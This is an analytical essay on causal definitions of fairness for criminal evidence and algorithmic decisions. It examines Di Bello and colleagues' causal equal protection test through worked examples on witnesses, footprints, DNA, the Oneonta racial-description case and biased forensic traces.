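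Suppose belonging to Group 2 makes a trait more common, so that 60 percent of Group 2 have it, compared with 20 percent of Group 1. The trait contributes to crime, and a court convicts everyone who has it. If everyone were made innocent, the trait would no longer contribute to crime, but the same people would still have it. An innocent person's risk of conviction would therefore be 60 percent in Group 2 and 20 percent in Group 1, so the court fails the test.

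Suppose another court relies on a trace that matches 90 percent of guilty people and 5 percent of innocent people in both groups, and that 30 percent of Group 2 and 10 percent of Group 1 are guilty. Once an intervention makes everyone innocent, these guilt rates no longer affect the calculation. The risk is 5 percent in each group, so the court passes the test.

### Observed innocence and imposed innocence

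At a 2023 workshop, Di Bello and colleagues described the principle as "counterfactual fairness conditional on the target variable". In their longer paper, posted in 2024 and last revised in February 2025, they set the outcome by intervention instead of conditioning on it, which changes the numbers.

The lender in the earlier example flagged everyone who had lost their job, which was 60 percent of Group 2 and 20 percent of Group 1. Its false positive rates were 40 percent for Group 2 and 10 percent for Group 1. Those rates exclude everyone who defaulted, including 360 of the 600 people flagged in Group 2. Under do[Y = 0], all 1,000 people in Group 2 repay, so all 600 flags are mistakes and the false positive rate is 60 percent. The same calculation gives 20 percent for Group 1.

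Both methods find a higher risk in Group 2 here, but they can disagree. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people, 500 of them unemployed, and that unemployment leads to crime more often in Group 2, whose members have less savings. Among the unemployed, 100 people commit a crime in Group 1 and 300 in Group 2, and nobody with a job commits one. A court that convicts all the unemployed will convict 400 of 900 innocent people in Group 1 (44 percent) and 200 of 700 in Group 2 (29 percent). But an unemployed person receives the same verdict in either group, and group membership doesn't affect who is unemployed, so the risk of conviction under do[Y = 0] is 50 percent in both groups, and the court passes the test.

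The opposite can happen if a predictor is perfect. If everyone with the trait commits the crime and nobody else does, a court that convicts everyone with the trait never convicts an innocent person. Its false positive rate is zero in both groups, but the test still gives risks of 60 and 20 percent. This is because the test measures how much the verdict would depend on group membership if nobody had committed the crime, not how many mistakes the court makes. It is hard to call these verdicts unfair in the same sense as a wrongful conviction, since everyone convicted is guilty. One could still defend the test's result by saying that the court would have convicted these people even if they had resisted temptation.

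### Witnesses and segregated neighborhoods

Diagnostic evidence can also fail the test. Di Bello and colleagues imagine witnesses who tell the truth but will testify only against Black people. Race then affects the evidence directly, as well as through any effect it has on who commits crimes.

If the witnesses never make mistakes, however, the equation for innocent people holds despite the unfairness, because no innocent person faces false testimony and both sides are zero. The equation for guilty people fails. If witnesses recognize 80 percent of culprits and a conviction requires their testimony, the risk of wrongful acquittal is 20 percent for guilty Black people and 100 percent for guilty white people. A guilty Black defendant can still complain that a white culprit would have gone free. If witnesses made honest mistakes, the equation for innocent people would fail too. Suppose they mistook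 5 percent of innocent people for the culprit and still kept quiet about the white ones. The risk of wrongful conviction would then be 5 percent for innocent Black people and zero for innocent white people.

In a subtler case, the witnesses are not prejudiced. Because of segregation and redlining (denying mortgages in Black neighborhoods), Black people tend to live closer to high-crime areas. Witnesses therefore see innocent Black people near crime scenes more often than innocent white people, so more innocent Black people face incriminating testimony. Di Bello and colleagues think that courts should not ignore this bias, but that banning eyewitness testimony because of it would be odd. They propose giving the testimony less weight when the defendant is Black, by just enough to cancel the effect of segregation.

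This solution violates the outcome-mediated path principle, because the discount creates a new route from race to the verdict that bypasses the crime. Di Bello and colleagues could have added an exception for influences that correct other influences, but they reject this as ad hoc. Instead, they add up the effects of all the routes that bypass the crime and judge the total, because an innocent defendant's risk of conviction depends on all these routes together. If one route adds four percentage points to the risk and another subtracts four, race has no net effect on the risk.

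### A discount that depends on race

Suppose that 60 percent of innocent Black people and 20 percent of innocent white people live near a crime scene. Witnesses report seeing 10 percent of the innocent people who live nearby, and none of those who live elsewhere. If the court convicts everyone whom a witness reports, the risk of conviction is 6 percent for innocent Black people and 2 percent for innocent white people. Now suppose the court applies the discount by requiring further evidence before it convicts a Black defendant. By bad luck, such evidence exists against a third of the innocent Black people whom witnesses reported. The risk for innocent Black people falls to 2 percent, the same as for innocent white people, so the court passes the test.

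But an innocent Black person who lives near the scene now has a 3.3 percent risk, while an innocent white neighbor still has a 10 percent risk, although witnesses are equally likely to report either of them. The averages are equal only because fewer white people live nearby. The white neighbor seems to have the kind of complaint the principle was meant to prevent.

The court could instead demand further evidence against everyone who lives nearby, whatever their race. Both neighbors would then face a risk of 3.3 percent. The average risk would be 2 percent for innocent Black people and about 0.7 percent for innocent white people, so the gap would shrink from 4 percentage points to 1.3. This policy is easier to justify to each defendant, since being near one's own home is weak evidence of guilt. But it fails causal equal protection, which the policy that treats the neighbors differently satisfies.

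The discount also affects guilty people. If witnesses report 60 percent of culprits of either race, and the further evidence exists against three quarters of the reported Black culprits, the court convicts 60 percent of white culprits and 45 percent of Black ones, so the matching equation for guilty people no longer holds. This may be acceptable because criminal law gives more weight to protecting the innocent, but a single discount will not generally equalize both kinds of error across races.

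Weighing the testimony accurately also differs from applying the required discount. If witnesses report 60 percent of culprits, the likelihood ratio is 60/2, or 30, for a white defendant and 60/6, or 10, for a Black defendant. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 1 and the court convicts at 19 to 1. It will then convict the white defendants whom witnesses report and acquit the Black ones. The risk of conviction is therefore 2 percent for innocent white defendants and zero for innocent Black defendants. Accurate weighing overcorrects because a verdict has to be yes or no.

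Plečko and Bareinboim give a more extreme example in *Mind the Gap*. A company has hired 49 percent of female applicants and 51 percent of male ones, and sex is the only information it has about them. If a program must predict each decision with a yes or no, the most accurate one will accept every man and reject every woman. Small differences in evidence can produce large differences in decisions, so a court would have to base its discount on the final risk of conviction.

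Di Bello and colleagues make a moral argument for the discount, but American law would be a serious obstacle to adopting it. Courts apply strict scrutiny to official uses of race, even those meant to help a disadvantaged group. The government must show that the policy serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. In 2023, the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard under this standard. Preventing wrongful convictions is surely a compelling interest, but an instruction to discount testimony because a defendant is Black would probably not be narrowly tailored, since the court could consider where the defendant lives instead. A defense lawyer can already ask a jury to do that without mentioning race.

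### People who never reach trial

Judging only the total influence creates a problem in the case of the biased jury, one of the cases that motivated the principle. If we take the defendants as the population, being Black raises an innocent defendant's risk of conviction through the jury's prejudice and lowers it through the weaker evidence that prosecutors brought against Black defendants. The two effects cancel, so the risk is 20 percent for innocent defendants of both races, and the trial system passes.

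Di Bello and colleagues clearly mean it to fail, and it does if we start counting before prosecutors decide whom to charge. Suppose there are 100 innocent suspects of each race, 50 with weak evidence against them and 50 with strong evidence. Prosecutors charge all the Black suspects but only the 50 white suspects who face strong evidence. The jury convicts 20 of the Black suspects and 10 of the white ones, so the risk of conviction is 20 percent for innocent Black suspects and 10 percent for innocent white suspects.

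The result of the test therefore depends on who is in the population, which the formula does not specify. Trial records contain only people whom prosecutors charged, and both race and the strength of the evidence affected whom they charged. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives a similar example from hiring. If the data come mainly from labor union records, and both liberal views and being hired make people more likely to join a union, the data will show a misleading relationship between politics and hiring.

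### Earlier causal versions of equal error rates

Another way to expose the biased jury is to separate the influences. *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) divides the gap in error rates between two groups into three parts. It begins with a white defendant who does not reoffend and holds that outcome fixed.

- **Direct:** how the prediction would change if the tool received a different race but the same prior convictions and other information.
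- **Indirect:** how it would change if the prior convictions became what they would have been for a Black defendant who does not reoffend, while the race the tool receives stayed the same.
- **Spurious:** how much the groups' predictions differ because of features that race does not cause but that are associated with it, such as age.

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that these parts, with suitable signs, always add up to the whole gap. For the biased jury, the direct part is 10 percentage points, because the jury convicts 30 percent of innocent Black defendants on strong evidence and 20 percent of innocent white defendants. The difference in the evidence offsets it by 10 points. Causal equal protection combines the direct and indirect influences into one figure and leaves out the spurious part.

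In a simulation, they trained a program to halve the total gap, from 47.6 to 23.8 percentage points. Its accuracy stayed at 90.4 percent, but the direct part grew from 38.1 to 62.0 points because the program had used one influence to offset another. When they limited each part separately, the total gap was again 23.8 points, the direct part fell to 19.1, and accuracy was 90.1 percent. An auditor who looked only at the total would have missed the increase in direct discrimination.

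They also tried the method on the COMPAS data. They could not estimate the parts for a tool that used prior convictions, because convictions also influence reoffending and no recorded information could separate the effects. Leaving out convictions let them remove almost all direct discrimination, but the resulting tool was 72.1 percent accurate, compared with 74.6 percent for an unrestricted tool that used convictions.

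Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, imagine changing what officials do rather than anyone's race or sex. Their criterion, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal error rates among people who would have had the same outcome if officials had done nothing.

In their example, a tool predicts perfectly which students will fail an exam without a tutor. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Some boys the tool flagged now pass, so they look like false positives. Judged by ordinary error rates, the tool seems unfair to boys, although it was right about all of them. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) formalizes the same distinction. If S is the prediction, Y is the observed outcome and Y⁰ is the outcome without intervention, ordinary equalized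 odds require S to be independent of the group given Y, and the counterfactual version requires S to be independent of the group given Y⁰.

Coston and colleagues prove that a tool with equal ordinary error rates has equal counterfactual error rates only if a further balance condition holds. They see little reason to expect that condition to hold when officials treat groups differently. In a criminal trial, the ordinary and counterfactual error rates are the same, because a verdict cannot change whether the defendant committed a past crime.

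They also object to tests that change a person's protected characteristic. A girl may be likely to fail because parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If the school treats her as if she had been male all along, it may conclude that she doesn't need a tutor. Holding the outcome fixed answers this objection in part, since a girl who will fail is then compared with a boy who will fail. If the school identifies students likely to fail from poor results on a practice exam, she gets a tutor. But if it relies on a cause of failure, such as a lack of support at home, causal equal protection would count against using evidence that could get her help.

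### The cost of causal constraints

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, by Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, examines what decision-makers give up by adopting causal definitions of fairness. The paper's main example is a college with limited places that wants both more graduates and a more diverse class. Officials may disagree about how much diversity matters, but they agree on which applicants within each group are stronger.

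The paper proves that, for almost every population and any admissions policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, counterfactual fairness or a path-specific version of it, there is an alternative that all these officials would prefer. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences in the data. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each causally fair policy produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than another policy with the same number of places. The rules could therefore also leave the groups they were meant to help worse off.

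The only policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery, in which every applicant has the same chance of admission. Consider the applicant with the highest chance. The definition requires this chance to equal the average chance for the scores the applicant might have had as a member of the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it is equally high. If race affects scores unpredictably, so that the applicant might have had any score, then everyone in the other group must have this same chance. Repeating the argument from the other group extends the result to everyone. The conclusion fails if race shifts every score by a fixed amount, because the college can then use two cutoffs that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such a uniform effect unlikely.

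Causal equal protection was not among the definitions they tested, and it should be less restrictive. It compares average risks for whole groups, not the chances of applicants with particular scores, so it does not force a lottery. A court that relies on a trace with the same error rate in both groups satisfies it without losing accuracy. A court that relies on predictive evidence usually has to give up some of that evidence or weigh it differently for each group, and may make more mistakes as a result.

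How much this matters depends on whether the principle is absolute. In their 2023 statement, Di Bello and colleagues call it a pro tanto principle, meaning that a violation always counts against a decision but other considerations, including lost accuracy, can outweigh it. A college can reasonably prefer a policy that everyone likes better, but an innocent defendant may have a claim that better results for other people do not override.

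### Whether race is a cause

The formula contains do[A], which assumes that someone could in principle change a person's race and let the rest of the causal graph adjust. Many statisticians follow the maxim "no causation without manipulation" and doubt that this makes sense for race or sex. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that such characteristics are not separate causes that belong in a graph as single variables. If living in a segregated neighborhood is part of what it is to be Black in a particular society, then race doesn't cause people to live there, and we cannot change race and then see whether the address changes.

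One reply is to change how other people perceive race. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers change the name on a job application or hide a person's appearance. This works for the prejudiced witnesses, who respond to what they see, but not for the effects of segregation, which built up over decades and do not depend on what a particular witness believes.

Di Bello and colleagues sketch another reply, which treats race as a difference in how strongly the other variables affect one another, rather than as a variable itself. Changing race would then mean changing the strength of the arrows. In their example, the evidence influences both the crime and the verdict (crime ← evidence → verdict), and race determines how strongly the evidence influences the crime. But making everyone innocent removes the arrow from evidence to crime, which is the one race is supposed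 to alter, so both sides of the equation are equal whatever the court does. The proposal could work only if race altered something else, such as how common the evidence is or how much weight the court gives it. Di Bello and colleagues leave the details for another paper.

More modestly, an analyst could study the effects of policies instead of the effect of race, estimating how the risk of conviction for innocent Black and white residents would change if a city were less segregated, or if witnesses did not know a suspect's race. These interventions are easier to imagine, but their estimated effects would not give a single measure of how much a person's race affects the risk of conviction.

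### Choosing the groups and the graph

Someone also has to decide which characteristics count. In a burglary case where the shoe prints are size 10, an innocent person who wears a size 10 faces a higher risk than one who wears a size 8. If every trait counted, almost any evidence would violate the principle. Di Bello and colleagues therefore limit it to protected characteristics and class, and say the list depends on moral considerations and policy. This is narrower than their 2023 version, which treated the use of a statistical profile as unfair whatever the group.

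Under the narrower version, using a violent childhood as evidence is unfair only if such childhoods are linked to another characteristic, such as class, race or sex. If poverty makes them more common, the evidence raises the risk for innocent people from poor families and violates the principle. If there were no such link, Di Bello and colleagues would allow the evidence. Yet an innocent defendant who was abused as a child would face the same extra risk in either case, so the link seems an odd basis for the complaint.

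The causal graph is a further difficulty because the same data can fit several graphs. If group membership caused the difference in job losses between the lender's two groups, perhaps through discrimination, the risks under the test are 60 and 20 percent. But if members of Group 2 happen to live where the declining industry is, changing a person's group would not change their chance of losing a job. With 1,000 people in each group, 800 of the 2,000 lost their jobs, so the risk under the test is 40 percent for both groups, and the lender passes. Further analysis of the same table cannot show which graph is right.

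Binkyte and colleagues suggest using an algorithm to propose a graph from the data and then asking experts to correct it. This may help when the experts know how a neighborhood or an industry developed. Anthis and Veitch point out, however, that nobody can directly observe counterfactuals in real data, so an analyst cannot check the answer against what would have happened. When experts disagree, the analyst can calculate the risks under each plausible graph. A court that fails the test under all of them has a problem whichever expert is right. If it fails under only one, someone may need to investigate hiring or housing before anyone can say whether its verdicts are unfair.

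## Whether the test clears footprints, fingerprints and descriptions

The footprint court convicted everyone whose shoes matched a print from the crime. It passed the test only on the assumption that group membership has no effect on shoe size. That assumption is wrong for sex, because men on average have larger feet than women. A men's size 10 print therefore puts innocent men at more risk than innocent women. Di Bello and colleagues notice this problem and add a starker case, in which a witness reports seeing a Black man at the scene. Such a report can incriminate only Black men. They still think a court may use both kinds of match if the witness or expert is not biased in some other way, and they argue that causal equal protection allows it.

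### The defense of match evidence

Wearing a size 10 does not incriminate anyone until investigators find a size 10 print. The evidence is the match between the shoe and the print, and the match depends on what happened at the scene. Di Bello and colleagues therefore place shoe size before the crime and the match after it:

sex → shoe size → burglary → match → verdict

In this graph, sex affects the verdict only through the burglary. This influence is outcome-mediated, so intervening to make everyone innocent should remove it. In their view, a violent childhood is different because it counts against a defendant as soon as the type of crime is known, before anyone has examined the scene.

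Di Bello and colleagues say that the arrow from shoe size to burglary is causal like the others. They mean that having size 10 feet makes a person more likely to commit a burglary in which the burglar leaves a size 10 print, not that people with size 10 feet are more inclined to burgle. But if the burglar's feet had been a size smaller, he would presumably have broken into the same apartment and left a size 9 print. Shoe size affects the print, not the decision to burgle. The arrow is correct only if the outcome is "a burglary with a size 10 print", which combines the crime with its trace. The charge is burglary, and the burglar is guilty of it whatever size print he leaves.

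### Matches by coincidence

Even if we accept that arrow, the graph still needs another, directly from shoe size to match. Whether a defendant matches depends on both the print and the defendant's own shoes, so an innocent person can match because somebody else with the same shoe size left the print.

Suppose that 15 percent of men and 1 percent of women wear the size found at the scene, and that a court convicts everyone who matches. Under do[Y = 0], every defendant is innocent and somebody else left the print, but 15 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women still match it:

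R(man) = 0.15, R(woman) = 0.01

Innocent men are 15 times as likely to be convicted as innocent women, so the court fails the test. The path sex → shoe size → match → verdict does not pass through the crime, so making everyone innocent does not block it. The equation for guilty people holds because anyone who left the print matches it. A real court would require more evidence than a shoe size. If that meant only one in ten of the innocent people who matched were convicted, the risk would fall to 1.5 percent for innocent men and 0.1 percent for innocent women, but the ratio would not change.

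An examiner can see only that the sizes agree, so an innocent person can match by coincidence. A defender of the test could try to avoid this problem by counting something as a match only if the defendant really left the print. No innocent person would then match, and both risks would be zero, but this definition would also exclude the mistakes that the test is supposed to compare.

Another possible defense of footprint evidence is that nobody does anything wrong when men grow larger feet. Di Bello and colleagues cannot easily use this defense, since they object to using income as evidence even when a group earns less only because its members choose not to compete for higher pay.

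The formula was supposed to accept a footprint as evidence and reject a violent childhood, but it rejects both. Few people would conclude that courts should stop using footprints, so there must be some other reason for accepting them.

### The risk before anyone finds the print

Di Bello and O'Neil judge risk from the position of lawmakers, who do not yet know the facts of any crime. From that position, a print of any size could turn up, and a witness could describe a person of any appearance, so any type of defendant could be falsely matched.

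The risk of a false match can still be unequal. Di Bello and O'Neil cite a review of many experiments, which found that a white eyewitness is 56 percent more likely than a Black one to misidentify an innocent Black suspect. They accept that such differences expose some innocent people to more incriminating evidence than others. But they argue that this need not cause more wrongful convictions, because jurors who weigh the evidence correctly will offset the difference, as with motives.

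An example with two shoe sizes shows how far this reply works. Fifteen percent of men and 1 percent of women wear the larger size, while 1 percent of men and 15 percent of women wear the smaller one. An innocent person matches only if the real offender wears the same size, so the relevant frequency is that size's frequency among the other possible offenders. Suppose 90 percent of them are men. The larger size then appears in 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 1 = 13.6 percent of prints. A guilty person is certain to match, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.136, or 7.4.

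| | Larger size | Smaller size |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prints with this size | 13.6% | 2.4% |
| Correct likelihood ratio of a match | 7.4 | 41.7 |
| Share × ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio based on the general population | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Share × ratio | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Innocent people who wear the larger size match more often, but each match counts for less, and the two effects cancel exactly. The same holds for any kind of evidence. Let E stand for each possible result of an examination, such as a match or no match. The average likelihood ratio for an innocent person is

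Σ P(E | innocent) × P(E | guilty)/P(E | innocent) = Σ P(E | guilty) = 1

If jurors use the correct ratios, the evidence therefore multiplies an innocent person's odds of guilt by 1 on average, however often false matches occur, and in this sense Di Bello and O'Neil are right.

But the balance depends on using the correct frequencies. An expert might use the general population, half of whom are women. Eight percent of people wear each size, so both ratios become 12.5, as the table shows. The evidence then counts too heavily against people who wear the larger size, most of whom are men, and too lightly against people who wear the smaller one. The expert in R v T faced a similar choice between frequencies for shoes that had passed through a forensic laboratory and frequencies for shoes sold in shops. Di Bello and O'Neil conclude that equal protection requires courts to tell jurors how often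 each kind of evidence misleads, but admit that courts often do not. One exception is New Jersey, whose Supreme Court decided in 2011 that jury instructions must cover why eyewitnesses can be unreliable.

As in the example of rich and poor defendants, even correct ratios do not guarantee equal risks of conviction. Suppose the jury again convicts when the odds of guilt reach 19 to 1. If the other evidence puts the odds at 3 to 1, a match raises them to 22 to 1 for the larger size and 125 to 1 for the smaller one. Both are enough to convict, so an innocent person who wears the larger size faces a risk of 13.6 percent, and one who wears the smaller size faces a risk of 2.4 percent. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 1, a match with the larger size is not enough to convict, so the risk falls to zero for the larger size and stays at 2.4 percent for the smaller one.

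In practice, the other evidence varies in strength between cases. A match brings the odds to 19 to 1 if they were already about 2.6 to 1 for the larger size or about 0.46 to 1 for the smaller one. The two risks are equal only if 5.7 times as many innocent defendants reach the lower odds as reach the higher odds. Di Bello and O'Neil reasonably assume that stronger evidence makes conviction more likely, but the risks would be equal only if it did so in exactly this proportion.

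On the same figures, with other evidence at 3 to 1 and counting only these two sizes, the risk before anyone finds a print is about 2.1 percent for an innocent man and 0.5 percent for an innocent woman. Considering the risk at this earlier stage reduces the ratio of men's risk to women's from 15 to about 4. The ratio stays above 1 because most of the prints come from men. If half of the possible offenders were women, both risks would be 1.3 percent.

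### Why a profile is different

Suppose the police suspected a man of 100 burglaries he did not commit. He wears the larger shoe size, and each burglar left a clear print. The prints would match his shoes in about 14 cases and clear him in about 86. If he also had a burglary record, it would count against him in all 100.

Profiles also have an average likelihood ratio of 1 among innocent people. In the earlier burglary example, the ratio is 80 for the 1 percent of people with a record and about 0.2 for everyone else, so the average is 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 0.2, or about 1. But this average is taken across different people, and someone with a record faces the ratio of 80 in every case, while someone who wears the larger shoe size faces a ratio of 7.4 in some cases and is cleared in the rest.

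Di Bello and O'Neil point out that jurors could equalize the risks only by giving the profile no weight against people who fit it, or by counting it just as heavily against people who don't, and either would misjudge the evidence.

This contrast gives a better reason for accepting footprints than the causal graph does. An innocent person may be unlucky in one case, but the rule that admits footprints does not disadvantage that person in every case. The contrast holds even for a very common size. If a size appeared in 90 percent of prints, it would match the same innocent people repeatedly, but each match would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

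The formula for causal equal protection misses this difference because it compares the average risks of two groups and does not follow one person from case to case. Di Bello and colleagues could add a condition that captures the difference, but they would then be relying on the viewpoint of the 2020 argument as well as the outcome-mediated path.

### From fingerprints to "a Black man"

Some matches depart much further from equal risk than others, depending on how often innocent members of each group match by chance. Fingerprints come closest to equal risk. The fine detail of the ridges differs even between identical twins, so a clear print should match almost no innocent person in any group. A smudged print that shows only a loop or a whorl is more likely to create unequal risk, because these broad patterns are more common in some populations than in others.

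Genetic variants differ in frequency between populations, so a DNA profile may be much more common in one group than in another. Suppose one person in 100 million has the profile in one group and one in a billion in another. Innocent members of the first group are then ten times as likely to match, which is not far from the ratio of 15 for the larger shoe size, but the difference in risk is only nine in a billion. A damaged sample can yield a partial profile with frequencies of, say, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and the difference is then large enough to matter. Di Bello and O'Neil note that a match with a common profile is weaker evidence. With full profiles and clear fingerprints, an innocent person is probably at greater risk from an error by an examiner or a machine than from a coincidental match.

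Strictly speaking, DNA and fingerprints both fail the formula if the chance of a coincidental match differs at all between groups. If the principle is only one consideration among others, as its authors said in 2023, a difference of nine in a billion should hardly count. Shoe size is harder to excuse because the difference in the example was 14 percentage points.

The description "a Black man" is the extreme case. Among innocent people, it matches every Black man and nobody else. Race is part of the description, so there is no need to ask how race might affect some other trait.

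Di Bello and colleagues (2026) discuss a standard that also separates strong matches from weak ones. Evidence gives a claim what the philosopher Martin Smith calls normic support if, given the evidence, the claim's being false would require an explanation. If a defendant's fingerprints were on a weapon and the defendant was innocent, we would want to know how they got there. Di Bello and colleagues say that case-specific evidence typically meets this standard and profiles do not. But by this standard, a weak match resembles a profile. If 15 percent of men wear the shoe size found at the scene, we need no explanation for why an innocent man wears it, and in a city where many people are Black, we need none for why an innocent man is Black.

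The description still connects a suspect to a particular crime, which a profile of Black men could not do. In the 2026 paper, Di Bello and colleagues imagine a robbery victim who sees two strangers and asks one of them to help search the other, whose ethnicity the victim associates with high-crime areas. They call the suspicion unwarranted because nothing connects that man to this robbery. If the victim had seen the robber, a description could connect him to it. The philosopher Annabelle Lever, in The Jury Expert, similarly separates "post-crime profiling", which starts from a witness's description, from preventive profiling, which uses statistics about who is likely to offend. She finds preventive profiling more troubling, partly because the police act before they know of any crime.

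### The search in Oneonta

In September 1992, somebody broke into a house just outside Oneonta, a small town in upstate New York, and attacked a 77-year-old woman. She did not see the man's face, but she told the police that he was Black, judging from his hand and forearm, and young, because he crossed the room quickly. She also said he had cut his hand with his knife during the struggle. A police dog followed a scent toward the local state college and then lost it.

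The police obtained a list of the college's Black male students and tried to question all of them. Over the next several days they stopped nonwhite people on the streets and looked at their hands. They questioned more than 200 people and found no suspect.

Oneonta had about 10,000 residents, fewer than 300 of them Black, and 7,500 students, about 150 of them Black. Suppose half of these 450 Black people were men, and that before the description anyone in the town was equally likely to be the attacker. The description would raise the probability for each Black man from 1 in 17,500 to 1 in 225. That is about a 78-fold increase, close to the ratio of 80 for a burglary record, but each man's probability would still be only about 0.4 percent.

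The cut was better evidence. If 2 percent of innocent people had a fresh cut on the hand, finding one on a Black man would raise the probability that he was the attacker to about 18 percent. The attack had caused the cut, and innocent people of any race were presumably about equally likely to have one. But officers looked for it only on people who fit the racial part of the description, so an innocent white person with a cut hand would not have come under suspicion.

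Black residents and students sued in *Brown, et al v. City of Oneonta* (2000), and three federal appeals judges on the Second Circuit held that the police had not violated the Equal Protection Clause. The judges reasoned that officers could act on a suspect's description, even if it consisted mainly of race and sex, as long as there was no other evidence of racial hostility. They added that race and sex alone will rarely justify a search or seizure under the Fourth Amendment, and they let some plaintiffs pursue claims that officers had detained them. The figure of 0.4 percent suggests why such a description is not enough to justify detaining any one person.

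The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and it refused, with five judges dissenting. Chief Judge John Walker defended the refusal in the Second Circuit's *Ricky Brown v. City of Oneonta, New York* (2000). He argued that the police had acted race-neutrally because they looked for whoever the victim described. He said that applying strict scrutiny to every description that mentions race would make officers afraid to question anyone, and that people in high-crime neighborhoods would suffer most. He added that courts would have to approve most such searches, since catching a dangerous criminal is nearly always a compelling interest, and that this might weaken the standard in other areas of law.

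Judge Calabresi, in *Brown v. City of Oneonta*, replied that the police had not followed the description. They had stopped more than 200 of the town's fewer than 300 Black residents, who could hardly all have been young men, and at least one was a woman. The plaintiffs also alleged that the lead investigator had told newspapers he wanted to examine the hands of all the Black people in the community. Calabresi argued that the police had created a racial classification of their own by ignoring everything in the description but race. Walker and another judge, Dennis Jacobs, found it implausible that officers with a description would ignore it. The trial court had dismissed the equal protection claim before anyone could test these allegations, so the appeal did not establish how many of the people questioned fit the description.

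Judge Chester Straub, in a dissent that Calabresi joined, thought that police who faithfully follow such a description could also be classifying people by race. He reasoned that the police decided how to use the victim's description, and that adding "young" to a mainly racial description does not make it race-neutral. The legal scholar Richard Banks went further in 2001, arguing that relying on a racial description is as much a racial classification as profiling is, because in both cases officials use race intentionally and innocent members of minorities bear the burden. On his account, courts that claim to be colorblind can accept such descriptions only by overlooking their racial content.

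Di Bello and colleagues, citing Banks, say that a witness's report of a Black man supports an inference that a demographic profile would not. The two positions are compatible, because a description can be good evidence about a particular crime and still sort people by race.

Walker's claim of neutrality would be stronger if the same rule placed similar burdens on people of every race, and in one respect it could. Suppose that after every crime of this kind the police questioned 200 men who fit the victim's description, that everyone in Oneonta who was not Black was white, and that offenders came from each group in proportion to its size. Most descriptions would be of white men, but the police would question only a small share of the men who fit them, compared with nearly everyone who fit a description of a Black man. An innocent man of either race would therefore have about a 2.3 percent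 chance of being questioned over any one crime.

But the police would have little reason to behave this way. Questioning 200 men would give them an 89 percent chance of reaching the attacker if he was described as Black, since about 225 men would fit the description, but a chance of only about 2 percent if he was described as white, since about 8,500 would fit. They would sweep the town only when the description was of a Black man, so a rule that never mentions a particular race would subject only the minority to sweeps.

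Prejudice can also influence which descriptions the police receive. Calabresi observed that after Italy passed its racial laws in 1938, people there began describing others to the police as "Jewish looking". He still accepted that police may sometimes use race. If a robber with a cut arm runs into a bar where only three other people fit the racial description, officers may reasonably ask all four to show their arms. But if someone swims naked in a park pond and a passerby notices a tattoo on his buttocks, the police may not ask every man of his race in town to undress. Calabresi distinguished these cases partly by the seriousness of the crime, the number of people affected and the intrusiveness of the questioning.

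He thought legislatures were better placed than courts to write such rules, and suggested they could require officers to ask a witness for traits other than race. Walker also preferred to leave any guidelines to elected bodies. In a law review article that uses Oneonta as its main case study, Sinha (2017) warns that descriptions based mostly on race can give the police vast discretion.

Di Bello and O'Neil allow that unequal risks may be easier to justify in policing than at trial. A mistaken stop is usually less harmful than a mistaken conviction, and innocent members of a group might accept more stops in exchange for greater safety. Walker's concern for high-crime neighborhoods fits this argument. But Di Bello and O'Neil also cite work suggesting that members of groups that already face injustice and stereotyping are more likely to find stops humiliating, which makes the exchange worse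 for them. In Oneonta, the stops did not lead to an arrest, so the people stopped did not get that benefit in return.

The NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in 2001, arguing that officers had stopped many people solely because of their race. The Court declined. Owens (2025) notes that the law is still much more lenient toward police who use race to decide whom to seize than toward universities that use it in admissions.

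## When the trace itself is biased

The footprint examples assumed that everyone handled the trace correctly. The offender has to leave a trace, investigators have to find it, a person or device has to record it, and someone has to read the record. Group membership can affect each stage, so evidence can be unfair even though the crime caused it.

For a guilty person, the probability that the evidence points to them is a product:

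P(evidence | guilty) = P(left) × P(found) × P(recorded) × P(read correctly)

Each probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages. If all four are 90 percent in one group and 80 percent in another, the evidence will point to 66 percent of guilty people in the first group and 41 percent in the second. An auditor with only those totals could not tell which stages caused the gap. Innocent people did not leave the offender's trace, so the evidence can point to them only if someone plants it or wrongly matches them to a real trace.

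### Leaving a trace

CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics center based at Iowa State University, describes a study in which examiners searched for fingerprints in an automated database. They never named the wrong person, but they reported no match for 41 percent of the test prints, although the people who left them were on file. CSAFE found that, in a sample of 373 prints, examiners were almost five times as likely to reach a wrong conclusion about the lowest-quality prints as about the highest-quality ones.

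If members of one group tended to leave poorer prints, perhaps because manual work had worn down their fingertips, more of its guilty members would escape detection, but on these figures its innocent members would not face a higher risk. Researchers could test for this difference by asking people from each group to handle the same objects and grading the prints before any examiner compared them.

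Police can also create a trace that no crime produced. *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States 2022* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2022) draws on the National Registry of Exonerations, an archive of people convicted in American courts and later cleared. It reports that police framed 259 of these people for drug crimes, and that 87 percent of those framed were Black. Planted drugs look like diagnostic evidence, but they are there because an officer decided to plant them. Testing the drugs would not expose the fraud, because the drugs may be real. An investigator would need to know which officers made the arrests and whether several of their defendants told similar stories.

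### Finding it

Most drug offenses go unreported, so police largely decide where to look for them. According to Gross and colleagues, Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at similar rates, but police stop, search and arrest Black people several times more often. In Harris County, Texas, a laboratory tested suspected drugs even after defendants had pleaded guilty. The results led to 157 exonerations, mostly because officers' field tests had been wrong. Black people made up 62 percent of those exonerated but 20 percent of the county's residents.

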